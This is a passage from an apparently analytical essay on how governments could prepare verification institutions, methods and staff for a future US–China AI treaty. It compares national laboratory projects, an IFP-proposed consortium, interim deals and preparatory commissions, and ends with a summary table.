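Supporters can reply that a predecessor could publish its designs and test failures but leave the choice of inspectors to the treaty's members. The seismic experts started without China and the Soviet bloc's full participation, and their design survived. This reply works better for methods than for staff, because a country can check a sensor by taking it apart but has no comparable way to check an inspector's loyalties.

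Preparation could also become a substitute for negotiation. Governments that want to look active can fund a laboratory for years without discussing limits, and opponents of a deal can always ask for one more test. Engineers cannot settle the political questions, however accurately they count chips. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers recommend rather than predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

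Harack and colleagues think preparation can still help negotiators, because new ways to verify missiles made more agreements realistic late in the Cold War. That is convincing where governments want a deal but fear cheating, though much less so where they disagree about who should be ahead. A predecessor's funders could at least set dates for its trials and send the results to negotiators, so that unfinished research would not be an excuse to put off talks indefinitely.

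Finally, governments could spend money on a treaty that never comes. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and in April 2019 Trump announced that the country would withdraw. *Signed but Not Sealed* examines the gap between signature and ratification in a database of 128 arms control agreements. It found no statistically significant link between this gap and a treaty's number of verification mechanisms, its provisions for disputes or whether it was bilateral. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the likelier cause, but their data cannot show this and leave out negotiations that never produced a text. Still, the result suggests that even excellent preparation would not get a treaty through the Senate.

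The sums at risk are fairly small. Based on the 2024 costs of the more established AI institutes, a team of 60 might need $20–30 million a year, or $100–150 million over five years. To reduce the risk of waste, IFP suggests choosing measures that would be useful even if the feared dangers never appeared. For example, a tamper-proof enclosure could help a company protect its models from theft, and chip tracking could help enforce export controls. Training a large inspectorate would be harder to justify on those grounds. The test-ban organisation's treaty had not taken effect by 2025, but its sensors have proved useful anyway.

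### National research programmes

A government could develop verification methods at home without waiting for an international body to agree on a budget. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what the United States should do if it took direct control of developing AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive abilities. She takes no position on whether it should take control. One of her seven safety features is a verification project in a Department of Energy national laboratory, so that the government could still choose an international agreement if racing ahead looked too dangerous.

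Hastings-Woodhouse suggests Sandia National Laboratories, which already works on remote sensing and verification. Its researchers could study how to detect a forbidden training run from its energy use, while a defence contract with NVIDIA would speed up work on monitoring built into chips. She would keep the project outside the main AI programme. The project's staff would then need less strict security clearances, and it could work with foreign partners such as Britain's Safeguarded AI project.

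A laboratory could do all this without the government taking over AI development, which is a strength of the idea. But Sandia also works on American nuclear weapons, and NVIDIA makes many of the chips that inspectors would check. Chinese engineers would probably want to examine every component of a device from either.

IFP's larger plan responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers. IFP wants CAISI, the American testing centre, to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Two government research funders,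 DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. IFP would give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work.

The plan also divides work between countries. American officials would use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly, while national AI institutes elsewhere would build their own technical capacity. This is sensible, since the joint work could provide the mutual vetting that an American programme lacks. But IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, partly to increase American leverage, so Beijing might see the consortium as part of an effort to hold China back.

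Some of this research has started on a small scale. Amodo is building a pilot that intercepts traffic on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and repeats parts of the computation to check what the chips did. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Because the team controls the test plan, its results are more credible than a manufacturer's own tests.

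### Combining bodies and dividing the work

A treaty could combine an existing organisation with a new one. The 38 multilateral mechanisms in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* offer some precedent for each. A body created by the treaty did the verification in about ten of them (26 per cent), and an existing outside body did it in about eight (21 per cent). The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing models.

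The work could also be done in stages. *The scramble* predicts decisions in conditions like those of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, rather than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to implement. It therefore proposes starting with a rough interim deal that relies on spies, satellites, inspectors and export data, and developing elaborate devices afterwards. Researchers would concentrate now on inspection procedures and other things governments could use and trust in the first weeks.

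Scher and colleagues also propose a staged approach, in which inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while the parties developed tamper-resistant monitoring that would reduce the number of inspections. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each would keep its own means of checking the other.

Under an interim deal, a predecessor could shorten the period of intrusive inspections. In the worked example, simple inspections would begin after 6 months with or without a predecessor. Without earlier research, less intrusive methods would arrive after 24 months, so foreign inspectors would read companies' code for 18 months. With 18 months of earlier research, those methods would be ready when inspections began, which could make the deal easier to accept and to keep.

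Governments could also set up a preparatory commission before a treaty was ready to sign, much as the American inspection agency trained for treaties that were still under negotiation. An early commission could draft declaration forms, model laws and rules for protecting secrets, and hire a core staff, but it would have the same problem with founding members as any other predecessor. Drafting laws early would save little time by itself. If the research and staffing work in the example were already done, methods and legal set-up would each still need 6 months, so halving the legal work would not bring inspections forward unless the methods were also ready sooner.

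| Proposal | Methods | People | Access arrangements that protect secrets | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | Yes | Engineers, but few inspectors | Partly, through less intrusive devices | No |
| Verification consortium (IFP) | Yes, with testbeds and a verifiable data centre | Engineers, but few inspectors | Partly, through the data centre | No |
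| Joint preparation by the United States and China (IFP) | Yes, with vetting by both sides | Working relations between specialists | Could draft and test them | No |
| Hybrid treaty body (Alva Myrdal Centre) | Could take over existing ones | Yes | Yes, if the treaty sets them | Yes, once the treaty takes effect |
| Interim deal, then better methods (*the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*) | Simple ones at first | Borrowed | Weak at first | Limited to what the deal grants |
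| Early preparatory commission | Procedures and forms | A core staff | Drafts | Draft laws, but no right of entry |
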